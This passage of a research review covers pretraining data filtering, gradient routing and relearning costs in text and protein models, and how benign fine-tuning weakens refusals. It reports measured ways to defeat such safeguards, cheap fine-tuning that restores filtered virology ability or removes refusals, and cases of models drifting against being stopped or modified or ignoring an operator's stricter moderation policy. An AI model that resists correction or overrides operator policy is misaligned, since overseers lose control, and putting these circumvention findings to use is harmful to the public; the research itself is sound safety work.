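where m is 1 or 0 for each unit, and "stop" leaves a value as it is but lets no gradient back through it. Both terms contain the same a, so the model's output does not change. During learning, however, only the units with m = 1 receive a correction from that example.

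Cloud and colleagues found that when they routed the learning from labelled material to chosen weights, learning from related material tended to end up there too, an effect they call absorption. In one test they routed the learning for the word "California" to a single number in a model's internal activity. That number also became closely associated with Oregon, Colorado and Texas, which they had not routed. In another test they removed what a small model had learned from stories about trees and forests. When they had labelled only some of those stories, routing worked better than filtering the labelled ones out of the training data.

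Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking, or SGTM. They first tested it by training a model with 64 million weights on stories in English and Spanish, with the aim of removing the Spanish. In each layer they reserved one of 32 attention heads (the parts that carry information between tokens) and 64 of 2,048 other units. Text labelled as Spanish changed only the reserved weights. For some of the English text they switched those weights off, so that the model learned to work without them. The remaining text trained the whole model as usual.

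If some Spanish stories are left unlabelled, a filtered model learns Spanish from them. Under SGTM, the reserved weights already handle Spanish, and Shilov and colleagues found that the unlabelled Spanish text mostly changed those weights too, so deleting them removes much of what the model learned from the missed stories. At every rate of missed labels they tried, the SGTM model was worse at Spanish than a filtered model, but it was also somewhat worse at English. Less Spanish leaked into the other weights as models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights, though that is a small range for predicting how commercial models would behave.

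The more realistic test trained a model of 254 million weights on English Wikipedia, using labels from an actual classifier, including its errors. Shilov and colleagues compared SGTM with a weak filter, which removed biology articles, and a strict one, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. At the same loss on general text, the SGTM model knew less biology than either filtered model, but SGTM slowed general learning by about 6%. The SGTM and strictly filtered models each needed 92 million tokens of biology text to catch up with an ordinary model in biology. The weakly filtered model needed 85 million, and a model treated with RMU needed 13 million.

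### Comparing the recovery costs

The table compares these amounts of training with the length of pretraining. For the last three rows, the pretraining total is an estimate that assumes 20 tokens per weight.

| Study | Treatment | Weights | Pretraining tokens | Further training | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Document filtering | 6.9 billion | 550 billion | 305 million (full length of the attack) | 0.055% |
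| Glarou and Jaggi | Document filtering | 1.03 billion | 20.6 billion | 0.10 million | 0.0005% |
| Glarou and Jaggi | Document filtering, then RMU | 1.03 billion | 20.6 billion | 0.15 million | 0.0007% |
| Glarou and Jaggi | Token filtering | 1.03 billion | 20.6 billion | 0.23 million | 0.001% |
| Glarou and Jaggi | Filtering with suppression | 1.03 billion | 20.6 billion | 2.09 million | 0.010% |
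| Shilov and colleagues | Weak document filtering | 254 million | about 5 billion | 85 million | about 1.7% |
| Shilov and colleagues | SGTM | 254 million | about 5 billion | 92 million | about 1.8% |
| Shilov and colleagues | RMU | 254 million | about 5 billion | 13 million | about 0.3% |

The figures for document filtering alone range from 0.0005% to 1.7%, a factor of more than 3,000. Model size cannot be the main reason for this range, because Glarou and Jaggi's filtered model, with 224 million weights, needed 0.12 million tokens, about 1/700 as many as Shilov and colleagues' weakly filtered model of similar size.

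Much of the gap probably comes from how each paper measured recovery. Shilov and colleagues required the filtered model to match the ordinary model on Wikipedia's biology articles, a kind of text the ordinary model had trained on throughout. Glarou and Jaggi used PubMed papers, but their unfiltered model had learned its medicine from educational web pages. Both of their models could have improved by seeing how such papers are written, but only the filtered one was shown any. The filtered model also started close to the target, with a loss only 0.21 higher at 1 billion weights. Each fine-tuning step used about 41,000 tokens, so 0.10 million tokens is two or three steps.

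Two or three steps of fine-tuning are unlikely to teach a model much medicine, and another of Glarou and Jaggi's measurements suggests that they did not. The filtered 521-million-parameter model caught up on medical prose but got no closer to answering medical questions. Before fine-tuning, its loss on the correct answers was 1.37 higher than the unfiltered model's. When its PubMed loss reached the target, the gap was 1.54.

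Suppression looks less impressive by the same measurement. At the equivalent point, the suppressed model's answer loss was still 2.32 above the unfiltered model's, and the token-filtered model's was 2.34 above. When Glarou and Jaggi continued fine-tuning to 0.08% of pretraining, the suppressed models stayed worse at medical questions than the models with document filtering, but the models with token filtering now matched the suppressed ones. So the twentyfold advantage applies to only one kind of text.

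O'Brien and colleagues used a different measure, accuracy on questions about hazardous biology. Their attack used 305 million tokens, but a different attack might have needed fewer. They used one learning rate, while Glarou and Jaggi searched for the rate that reached the target fastest on each model. The studies also covered different subjects, and learning the details of virology may take far more text than learning the vocabulary of medicine.

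Even the more demanding attacks use little compute compared with pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues' longest attack took about 17 hours on two processors. Filtering can make an openly released model less useful to someone without the right data or skill, but it cannot stop a well-equipped group from teaching the model the material that was left out.

### What a filtered model can still do

A filtered model can still use hazardous facts in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biology papers and gave the models the abstract that contained each answer. The filtered models did well because filtering had not impaired their general reading comprehension. Circuit breaking prevented this, and combining it with filtering resisted attacks better than either method alone. No combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. O'Brien and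 colleagues add that a person who can find the right passage may not need the model's help, though this is less reassuring if the model can search for the passage itself.

Classifiers miss some documents they should remove and remove others they should keep. Glarou and Jaggi set their filter to catch 99% of medical documents, and more than half of what it removed was not medical. The threshold that best balanced the two kinds of error would have left in 15% of the medical documents. A good test score doesn't guarantee a good filter. Chen and colleagues' most accurate classifier scored 0.96 out of 1 on test documents written by a language model. When they added it as a second stage of filtering, the resulting model did slightly better on the weapons questions than one trained without any filter.

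Rathi and Radford measured how much such errors matter by flipping some labels at random. Even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A stricter threshold can compensate for a poor classifier, but it removes more useful text, and the developer then needs a larger model to make up for the loss. When Rathi and Radford started filtering only after the first 40% of pretraining, its effect shrank by about a factor of ten.

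Models also get worse at neighbouring subjects, to varying degrees. In Glarou and Jaggi's 1-billion-weight models, the loss on biology questions rose by 0.44 with document filtering, 0.59 with suppression and 1.01 with token filtering, while general knowledge barely changed. Rathi and Radford saw only a slight drop in biology. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a summary by the non-profit group that led O'Brien and colleagues' work, describes removing about 10% of the training data with little effect on most benchmarks. EleutherAI concluded that filtering too little is a more common problem than filtering too much. This may be true of broad tests, but they may not show how much a model has lost in a specific field such as virology.

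Removing a subject from pretraining doesn't necessarily make a model worse at refusing questions on it. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The model with removed tokens refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing more ordinary ones. The model with filtered documents generalised badly and also refused many ordinary questions. Rathi and Radford suggest that after token filtering, the model only has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. If so, the same model would struggle to refuse some medical questions while answering others. They did find, using probes, that it was poor at telling branches of medicine apart.

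### Whether filtering still works in larger models

By some measures, filtering seems to work better in larger models. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, the loss of effective computation grew with model size, reaching 7,000-fold at 1.8 billion weights. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, the advantage of suppression over plain filtering also grew with model size.

Larger filtered models, however, needed less training relative to their pretraining to learn what had been filtered out. Glarou and Jaggi's smallest filtered model saw about 2.3 billion tokens in pretraining and needed 0.13 million, or 0.006% as many, to reach the PubMed target. The largest saw nine times as much text in pretraining but needed slightly fewer tokens to reach the target, or 0.0005% of its pretraining total. Even with suppression, the share fell from 0.017% to 0.010%, although the largest model had a milder form of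 suppression. Rathi and Radford found the same trend in fine-tuning. Filtering remained more resistant to relearning than RMU only because RMU's resistance fell faster.

As models grow, an unfiltered model learns more medicine, so a filtered one falls further behind. But the filtered model also gets better at learning from fine-tuning. Which trend matters more depends on whether the person misusing the model has the data and access needed to fine-tune it.

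Beyond this range, there are only predictions. Rathi and Radford warn that filtering could stop improving with scale and then get worse, if very capable models learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip through or from a handful in the prompt. O'Brien writes in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* that simple filtering seems effective, but some commentators object that a generally intelligent system would work out the missing knowledge. The objection is reasonable in principle, since people worked it out once. But none of these studies tested it, and a model that can infer a general principle may still lack the experimental details that a weapon requires. Protein models trained without data on viruses offer a separate test of how much a model can infer.

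An Anthropic employee who works on misuse has since explained why the company chose other safeguards for chemical and biological weapons. The employee said that experiments with removing only the text directly about weapons had shown little effect, but gave no measurements, so outsiders cannot tell how thorough the filtering was. The employee expected broader filtering to remove too much useful science, and also predicted that filtering would matter less as models do more of their own research with tools. O'Brien and colleagues' test with abstracts in the prompt gives some support to that last prediction.

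OpenAI says it filtered hazardous biology out of the pretraining data for an openly released model, according to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, one of the *Deep Ignorance* researchers, told Fortune that the large companies could easily run this kind of study but are "incredibly secretive" about pretraining. So far, the largest filtered models with published relearning tests have 6.9 billion weights.

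The small amount of compute needed for relearning can also help the developer. Rathi and Radford propose giving the public a filtered model and reserving a fully capable version for vetted users such as biologists. The developer could produce the second version by training the first on the withheld text, rather than pretraining twice.

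## Protein models trained without viruses

Protein databases record which organism each protein comes from, so a developer who wants to leave out viral proteins can find most of them by label. Rathi and Radford, by contrast, had to train a classifier to guess which words were medical. Protein models are also small enough for researchers to train filtered and unfiltered versions at several sizes, so they show more clearly than text models how much a filter removes and how long the effect lasts.

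A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in twenty standard kinds, so biologists can write it as a string of letters. A protein language model trains on millions of these strings. ESM-2, one of the most widely used, learns by predicting hidden letters from the rest of the string. To do this well, it has to learn regularities such as which positions tolerate a change and which amino acids touch when the chain folds. Researchers use such models to predict protein structures and to design new proteins that bind to a chosen target. Biohub (2026), a research organisation in California, gave these as the main uses of its latest release. Researchers also apply the models to viruses. The University of Glasgow's *Protein Language Models could transform outbreak response* describes how ESM-2 identified where mutations were likely to accumulate in the spike protein of the virus that causes COVID-19.

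The same ability could help someone design a more dangerous virus. Developers usually publish the weights of these models, so they cannot rely on monitoring users, and some have filtered the training data instead. According to the *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*, the developers of the protein model ESM3-open removed data related to viruses and some proteins from organisms on a US list of dangerous agents. The developers of Evo 2, which was trained on about 9 trillion letters of DNA, left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. *The time window before biological AI spreads* notes that this weakened Evo 2's predictions about human viruses.

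### What the filter took away

In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published a test of this safeguard with academic and non-profit partners. For *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained 23 models of the ESM-2 design from scratch, with 8 million to 3 billion weights. They trained each model on about 315 billion tokens, each token being one amino acid.

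The researchers used four filters, and each removed everything the narrower ones did. The narrowest removed virus families that infect humans, about 0.11% of the roughly 49.5 million training sequences. The next removed all virus families that infect eukaryotes (0.26%), and the third removed all viruses (0.88%). The widest also removed proteins from other organisms that closely resembled a viral protein, bringing the total to 4.8%. The 3-billion-weight models were trained only on unfiltered data or on data from one of the two widest filters.

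Maiwald and colleagues tested the models in three ways. First, they measured the loss on hidden amino acids in nats, the unit based on natural logarithms. A model that gave all twenty amino acids equal probability would have a loss of ln 20, or about 3.0 nats. Second, they compared the models' predictions about mutations with laboratory measurements, using a rank correlation that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none. Third, they used a probe to predict, from the models' internal activity, which distant parts of a chain touch in the folded protein.

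The table shows how filtering changed the results on viral proteins, compared with an unfiltered model of the same size. A rise in loss or a fall in correlation means worse performance.

| Weights | Loss, all viruses removed | Loss, viruses and similar proteins removed | Mutation correlation, all viruses removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | +0.006 | +0.01 | +0.001 |
| 35 million | +0.019 | +0.02 | −0.002 |
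| 150 million | +0.074 | +0.09 | −0.019 |
| 650 million | +0.125 | +0.16 | −0.068 |
| 3 billion | +0.173 | +0.26 | −0.124 |

A difference of 0.26 nats means the unfiltered model typically gave the right amino acid about 30% more probability than the filtered one (e^0.26 ≈ 1.3). The changes in mutation correlation were statistically significant only in the two largest models. Removing all viruses from the training data lowered the 3-billion-weight model's precision on contacts within viral proteins by 2.8 percentage points.

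Removing all viruses from the training data hardly changed performance on other proteins. The loss stayed within 0.008 nats of the unfiltered model's at every size, and the largest model predicted contacts slightly better. Glarou and Jaggi's filtered language models lost more performance on neighbouring subjects.

The damage grew with size mainly because larger unfiltered models learned more about viruses. Between the smallest and the largest model, the mutation correlation on viral proteins rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered version and 0.071 for the filtered one. The filtered models therefore improved about 36% as much without training on viruses, with an uncertainty range of 13% to 60%. This is some evidence for the objection that a capable model can work out what its developer left out, but the gap between the two versions was still widening at 3 billion weights.

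In the largest model trained without viruses, retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about 77.5% of the total rise in loss. The unfiltered models performed best on this family, so there was more performance to lose. Retroviruses made up 18% of the viral test sequences but only about 3% of the viral sequences the filter removed, so the average rise depends heavily on which viruses are tested. A rough calculation from these figures gives a rise of about 0.75 nats for retroviruses and 0.05 for other viruses. Retroviruses were also the only family for which Maiwald and colleagues could be confident of any decline in the results on mutations.

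A filter that looks effective on average may therefore do little to reduce a model's ability to predict a particular pathogen's proteins. For most viruses, this is partly because ESM-2 predicts viral proteins poorly even without filtering, so there is little ability to remove.

### The price of putting it back

Maiwald and colleagues then trained the filtered models on the viral proteins they had withheld. They counted a model as recovered when it matched the unfiltered model of the same size.

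Recovering the 3-billion-weight model's loss on phages (viruses that infect bacteria) and unclassified viruses took the most compute, 14 to 24 exaFLOPs (one exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations). The range is wide because Maiwald and colleagues tested this model at only four points during the training.

They converted this into money using the H100, a processor common in AI data centres. Its peak speed is 989 trillion operations a second, and they assumed that training achieves 34% of that. In one hour, an H100 then performs

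989 × 10¹² × 0.34 × 3,600 ≈ 1.21 × 10¹⁸ operations

or 1.21 exaFLOPs. Dividing 14 and 24 by 1.21 gives about 12 and 20 hours. At 4 dollars an hour, that comes to 47 to 79 dollars. (The lower figure comes from the unrounded count; starting from exactly 14 gives 46.) The assumed 34% is cautious, since Meta measured 38–43% when it trained its Llama 3 models.

Maiwald and colleagues do not give a cost for pretraining, but a common rule of thumb allows a rough estimate, which is not theirs. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, so the largest model needed

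6 × 3 × 10⁹ × 315 × 10⁹ ≈ 5.7 × 10²¹ operations

or about 5,700 exaFLOPs. At the same speed and price, that is roughly 4,700 hours and 19,000 dollars. Recovery therefore cost between 0.25% and 0.42% as much as pretraining. That share lies within the wide range found for filtered language models. In money, O'Brien and colleagues' attack was about as cheap. Maiwald and colleagues put a single run at roughly 50 dollars.

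Other abilities took less compute to recover. The largest model's mutation predictions recovered after 4.8 to 7.1 exaFLOPs, or about 16 to 23 dollars. The 650-million-weight model's loss on phages and unclassified viruses recovered after 4.1 to 4.6 exaFLOPs. By the first test, after at most 0.6 exaFLOPs, or about 2 dollars, the same model had caught up on the human-infecting viruses outside official lists of dangerous pathogens. This group includes most of the retroviruses in the test, so the largest gap was among the quickest to close.

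Averages can hide lasting damage to parts of an ability. After the full recovery training, the model's correlations on individual mutation experiments were all within 0.136 of the unfiltered model's, but a few were still noticeably lower. Another test suggests that the recovery was otherwise sound. When Maiwald and colleagues trained both models on laboratory measurements of mutations, the two scored within 0.001 of each other on viral proteins and within 0.005 on other proteins.

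Recovery also raised the loss on non-viral proteins. At 650 million weights, the increase was 0.011 to 0.026 nats by the time viral performance had returned, a larger change than filtering had caused. The likely cause is ordinary forgetting, since the recovery training used only viral proteins. The increase was less than a tenth of the viral gap that the training closed, and the model's contact predictions for non-viral proteins improved slightly, so someone who restored the viral ability would lose little else.

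### Does relearning get harder as models grow?

In the protein models, the share of pretraining needed for recovery grew with size. Rathi and Radford found the opposite in language models.

Part of the disagreement comes from how the two groups trained their models. Rathi and Radford gave larger models proportionally more text. If a model ten times as large needs the same number of tokens to relearn a subject, those tokens are a tenth as large a share of its pretraining. Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same 315 billion tokens, so the share can fall only if the larger model needs fewer tokens to relearn the subject.

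The two smallest protein models recovered within 0.13 billion tokens, while the 650-million-weight model needed about a billion. Maiwald and colleagues had expected larger models to need fewer tokens. Larger models did improve more with each training step, but they started so much further behind that they still needed more. In Glarou and Jaggi's language models, by contrast, the number of tokens needed to relearn medical prose hardly changed with model size.

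The trend is less certain at the top of the range. The 3-billion-weight model takes 4.1 times as much computation per training token as the 650-million-weight model. Dividing the larger model's 14 to 24 exaFLOPs by 4.1 gives 3.4 to 5.9, a range that includes the 650-million-weight model's 4.1 to 4.6. The largest model therefore needed more computation, but it may not have needed more tokens. The small models are also a poor baseline, because they had learned so little about viruses that there was almost nothing to recover. Each combination of size and filter had only one training run, so chance differences between runs could affect the comparison.

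Maiwald and colleagues suggest that the computing cost of undoing the filter could become an obstacle for much larger models. If it stayed at 0.25–0.42% of the pretraining cost, it would be $25,000 to $42,000 for a model that cost $10 million to pretrain.

### What filtering can justify

The $79 figure covers only processor time on the successful run, not the work of finding and preparing the data. Maiwald and colleagues consider this omission reasonable for protein models because most of the relevant sequences are already public. It would be less reasonable for a language model if the missing material were scattered across technical papers or unpublished.

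The largest filtered model regained some of the lost ability without seeing the withheld sequences. Maiwald and colleagues trained it on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, which the filter had never excluded, and this closed 63% of its original gap with the unfiltered model in mutation predictions for viral proteins. The same training also improved the unfiltered model, so the filtered model remained behind. Still, a developer cannot assume that a filtered model will never perform better than it did at release.

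The price also depends on having someone who knows how to train a model, but that expertise is becoming less necessary. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* reports that AI coding agents can make up for missing expertise in modifying Evo 2, although GovAI thinks the risk of misuse is probably low because other public models already outperform it.

AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) reports that developers have sometimes cited filtering as a reason they can safely publish a model's weights. The protein experiments support part of that argument. Someone who downloads a filtered model and uses it unchanged gets worse predictions about viruses, while other research is almost unaffected. But the evidence is against the claim that the published model will stay worse at these predictions, at least for models of this size and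 for data that anyone can obtain.

How far this applies to Evo 2 and ESM3-open is less clear. Wei, Siegel and Henderson warn in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* that filtering is limited protection for open models such as Evo 2. But Maiwald and colleagues point out that nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have performed without its filter, so it is unclear what full recovery would mean. They also did not test ESM3-open, which differs from ESM-2 in design. A better score on viral proteins does not directly show that a model is more dangerous, because no benchmark yet connects the two for this kind of model.

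Developers can also give other reasons for an open release. For the 2026 protein model described in *ESMC 6B*, Biohub cites risk assessments and tests of abilities relevant to misuse. It also blocks requests involving controlled pathogens and toxins on its own website, but not on copies of the weights that people run themselves.

Maiwald and colleagues conclude that developers may need to restrict access to the models, or to the data that would restore what the filter removed. One of their results supports restricting data. When they removed only some virus families from the training data, the 650-million-weight model became worse mainly at those families and changed little on the rest, so it had evidently not learned much about one family from the others. If that holds for other models, withholding sequences from a newly studied family could keep a model weak at that family. This would not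 work for the families in the experiment, because their sequences are already in public databases.

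## Refusals after ordinary fine-tuning

Filtering and unlearning are meant to limit what a model can do. Developers also use post-training to give most chat models a disposition to refuse harmful requests. If a company then fine-tunes such a model on its own harmless data, the model may refuse less often. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reported that common, harmless datasets could weaken refusals, though harmful data had a larger effect. Anyone who can train a model's weights can also remove its refusals on purpose, at little cost, but the accidental losses are the better test of whether unrelated data can remove a disposition.

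### Which harmless data weaken refusals

Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion weights. They trained them on five harmless datasets: Alpaca and Dolly (general instructions with answers), Code-Alpaca (programming requests), GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and MedQA (medical exam questions). Most runs used LoRA and took 200 steps on 1,600 examples. They then gave each version 288 harmful requests and had another language model judge its answers.

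In 84 of the 138 versions, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. In the main set of LoRA runs, fine-tuning on Alpaca had this effect all 21 times, and the median rise was 22 points. Dolly produced the same median rise but reached the 10-point mark in only 18 runs. Code-Alpaca reached it in 15 runs, and its median rise was 15 points. MedQA never had this effect, and GSM8K had it only in OLMo-2-13B, where compliance rose by 23 to 35 points. Before fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B refused to explain how to rob a bank. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, it began to list the steps of a heist, but after the same amount of GSM8K it still refused.

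Training every weight weakened refusals more than LoRA did in the two models where Cao and colleagues tried both. Repeating a run with different random seeds also changed compliance, typically by 5 points and once by 26, so a customer who has tested one fine-tuned version cannot assume the next will behave the same way.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper that shares some authors with the 2023 study, also found large differences between datasets and models. Before fine-tuning, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers to 1.5% of harmful requests. The rate rose to 23.4% after training on conversation summaries, 15.4% after database queries and 3.3% after GSM8K. Gemma-1.1-7B's rate stayed below 3% after training on each of the three.

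### The amount of training and the loss function

In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) compared six fine-tuning methods on the same tasks, using 25,000 to 800,000 tokens of training. They measured how often a model complied with harmful requests phrased in five standard ways meant to get around refusals. They report that the methods barely differed up to 50,000 tokens but diverged from about 200,000 onward. Models became more vulnerable under ordinary supervised fine-tuning and under DPO, which trains a model to prefer one answer to another. ORPO, which combines supervised and preference training, had the lowest compliance rate on GSM8K, at 8.7% after 800,000 tokens.

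Their averages over all training lengths support only part of this. On GSM8K, the rate was 6.8% for ORPO and 8.5% for ordinary fine-tuning. But fine-tuning with a penalty for moving away from the original model, which Vennemeyer and colleagues count as a protective method, had a rate of 11.5%. On legal questions, all six methods scored between 11.8% and 12.3%, with margins of error of almost 2 points. These figures don't show that the loss function reliably protects refusals, though averages can hide differences that appear late in training. ORPO's training pairs also included unsafe answers marked as rejected, which gave the model safety training that ordinary fine-tuning did not. DPO used such pairs too, with little apparent benefit.

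After 400,000 to 800,000 tokens of ordinary fine-tuning on GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B also gave more answers typical of narcissistic, Machiavellian or psychopathic personalities. These traits did not measurably change when the model was trained with ORPO or with the penalty. The penalty held them steady without making the model better at resisting harmful requests, which is a reason to measure such traits separately from refusals.

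### Telling drift from noise

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calculated how small a change in disposition a test can detect. Each model answered every question twice, and the difference between its two sets of answers showed how much apparent drift was noise. The smallest drift a test will detect 80% of the time is 2.8 standard errors. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of independent questions, so detecting a drift half as large takes four times as many questions.

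In a preliminary run, Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on subtly harmful medical advice. The overall score across seven dispositions fell by 2.6 points, within the noise. But the model's tendency to decline resources it did not need fell by about 18 points, and its acceptance of being stopped or modified fell by about 16, a borderline result. Kaplan wrote new questions for these two traits and retested the model. The first fall shrank to 12 points, and the second was no longer reliable. Some shrinkage is normal when a researcher selects the largest effects to retest.

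Those falls followed harmful training. Training on correct answers to the same medical questions did not reliably worsen either trait, but it weakened refusals by 19 points in Llama 3.1 8B and by 31 in Qwen with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. Kaplan had not planned these comparisons, and the refusal test had only 35 questions. The smallest falls it could reliably detect were about 20 points in Llama and 23 in Qwen, so the evidence from Llama is marginal.

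With reasoning switched on, Qwen's refusals fell by only 9 points, which is within the noise. Reasoning also hid other kinds of drift. After training on advice that was 75% harmful, the model scored 1 point lower on declining resources than the version trained on correct advice when both reasoned first, and 30 points lower when neither did. A customer who tests a model with reasoning on, then turns it off to save money, may be using a model that behaves quite differently from the one that passed the test.

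### Safety training and the first few words

Qi and colleagues explain the fragility of refusals by how they begin. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of its replies to harmful requests. Safety training can achieve this by changing the probabilities of the first few tokens and little else. If x is a request, h a harmful reply and h₁ the first token of that reply, then

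P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) · P(rest of h | x, h₁)

Suppose the probability that the model begins a harmful reply is 0.5, and the probability that it completes the reply once begun is 0.2. The probability of the whole reply is then 0.1. Cutting the first factor to 0.0001 reduces the product to 0.00002, but the second factor is still 0.2. Later training that returns the first factor to 0.5 therefore returns the probability of the whole reply to 0.1.

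Two measurements support this explanation. Qi and colleagues took base models, which had received no safety training, and began their replies with the opening words of a refusal. With the most effective opening, the rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% in Llama-2-7B and from 85.4% to 1.0% in Gemma-7B, so the models could already continue a refusal. They also found that the token probabilities of the base models and their safety-trained versions differed most at the first few tokens of a reply.

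Cao and colleagues looked for the change inside their 138 models. They trained probes on each original model to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, then applied the same probes, unchanged, to its fine-tuned versions. They measured the separation as

d′ = (mean score of harmful requests − mean score of harmless requests) ÷ standard deviation

where the standard deviation is the typical spread of scores within each group. Dividing the fine-tuned model's d′ by the original's gives the share of the separation that remains. At the last token of the request, this share was between 0.97 and 1.13 in every version. At the last token before the reply, where the model computes its first word, the median was 0.38 in versions that refused less and 0.87 in the others. The requests that a model went on to answer had moved furthest towards the harmless side.

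These models still contain the information that a request is harmful, but they act on it differently. This counts against the explanation that they have forgotten how to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) likewise found that fine-tuning suppressed refusals in models that process sound but left their detection of harm intact. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues that harmless fine-tuning disrupts a mechanism on the output side of the model, which would explain why refusals are easy to lose and to recover.

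Cao and colleagues drew most of their harmful and harmless requests from different collections, which made the two groups easier for the probes to tell apart. On requests from other sources, the share that remained in the versions that refused less was 0.84 at the end of the request, still well above the 0.46 just before the reply. Probes also cannot show that the model uses the information they detect, and Cao and colleagues did not test whether the change before the reply causes the loss of refusals.

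The importance of the first words doesn't by itself explain why Alpaca weakens refusals and GSM8K usually doesn't. Plausibly, Alpaca teaches a model to start answering any kind of request immediately, whereas GSM8K teaches this only for mathematics problems. That would leave OLMo-2-13B as an unexplained exception.

### The pull of the larger dataset

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) propose a different cause, elasticity, in *Language Models Resist Alignment*. They argue that further training pulls a model back towards the distribution of the data that made up most of its earlier training. Safety examples are a tiny part of that data, so the behaviour learned from them would weaken first.

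Their theorem treats a model as a way to compress text, since a model that predicts text well can encode it in fewer bits. D₁ is the pretraining data, D₂ the much smaller set of alignment data and D₃ a still smaller new dataset, and |D| stands for the size of a dataset. γ₁ and γ₂ measure how poorly the model compresses D₁ and D₂. The main relation is

dγ₂/dl = Θ(k · dγ₁/dl), where k = |D₁|/|D₂| and l = |D₃|/|D₂|

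The derivatives give the rate at which compression worsens as the new dataset grows, and Θ means "equal up to a constant factor". If a model read 2 trillion tokens in pretraining and 200 million in alignment training, k is 10,000. New data that cost the model 0.00001 bits per token on pretraining text would then cost it roughly 0.1 bits per token on the alignment data. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further. (The signs in the paper are inconsistent. By its formal definition a higher normalised rate means better compression, but the text interprets it as worse.)

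The theorem assumes that the model trains on all three datasets together, whereas a customer's fine-tuning comes after all other training. The theorem therefore describes the counterfactual claim, which is how a model would differ if its original training mixture had been different. It also accounts only for dataset size, which cannot be the whole explanation, because Cao and colleagues' Alpaca and GSM8K runs used the same number of examples but had very different effects.

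Ji and colleagues also trained two small models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models that had seen more safe answers began safer, but their safety fell faster and ended lower. The theorem seems to predict the opposite, because a larger D₂ makes k smaller. The initial fall was also steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining. But unsafe answers directly oppose the earlier training, so these experiments do not test what harmless data would do. In Cao and colleagues' LoRA runs on Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion weights, the highest compliance rates were 34%, 36% and 22%. These results give no sign that harmless fine-tuning does more damage in larger models.

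### When fine-tuning brings refusals back

Models that regained their refusals pose a stronger challenge to elasticity. Steering strengthens or weakens an internal feature linked to a behaviour, and developers can write the change permanently into the weights. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) used steering to make five chat models refuse less or answer more briefly, then gave them routine further training. An earlier version, presented at an ICLR 2026 workshop as *Does Downstream Fine-Tuning Undo Embedded Activation Steering?*, described such changes as "durable but not unconditionally robust".

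| Average over five models | Original | After steering | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 90% | 6% | 61% | 7% |
| Length of a brief answer, in tokens | 108 | 61 | 69 | 59 |

Supervised fine-tuning restored most of the refusals but reversed less than 1% of the change to the weights. The models now refused through a different mechanism, much as Jain and colleagues' small models acquired new behaviour without losing the old computation. The refusals had originally come from post-training, so fine-tuning was returning the models to behaviour learned from a smaller dataset than the pretraining data. If dataset size alone determined the direction of change, their outputs should have kept getting closer to pretraining text.

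The likely cause is the content of the new data. OpenOrca, the instruction dataset used for supervised fine-tuning, contains some refusals (about 0.1% of its examples) but few examples that work against brevity. The reinforcement learning used other data and a weaker signal in favour of refusing, so the two methods are not directly comparable. Recovery also varied by model, with Llama-3-8B regaining about half of its lost refusals and SOLAR-10.7B regaining all of them.

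Glass and colleagues also fine-tuned the five original models on OpenOrca, without steering, and their average refusal rate rose from 90% to 94%. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, refused 99% of harmful requests after 1,024 steps of training that updated all its weights. When Cao and colleagues trained all the weights of the same model for 200 steps on Alpaca, Dolly or Code-Alpaca, it complied with 54% to 84% of harmful requests. A few refusals in the training data may be enough to prevent this loss of refusals, but the two studies differ in too many ways to establish this, and Glass and colleagues did not vary the share of refusals.

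### Decisions that resist an operator

Some safety-related decisions are hard to change even when an operator has a legitimate reason for changing them. In *Alignment Inertia*, Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B to moderate online content by answering "remove" or "allow". Each model first made its decisions without a policy. The researchers then gave it a stricter or more permissive policy and counted how many of the relevant decisions it reversed. Under a stricter policy on health claims, Llama removed only 10.2% of the claims it had first allowed.

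Part of this apparent resistance was correct, because the stricter policy still permitted claims that mainstream medicine supports. The false claims are better evidence of resistance. Llama still allowed 83% of the false claims it had previously let through, despite the instruction, but Mistral removed 83% of those it had let through, so the resistance is not common to all models.

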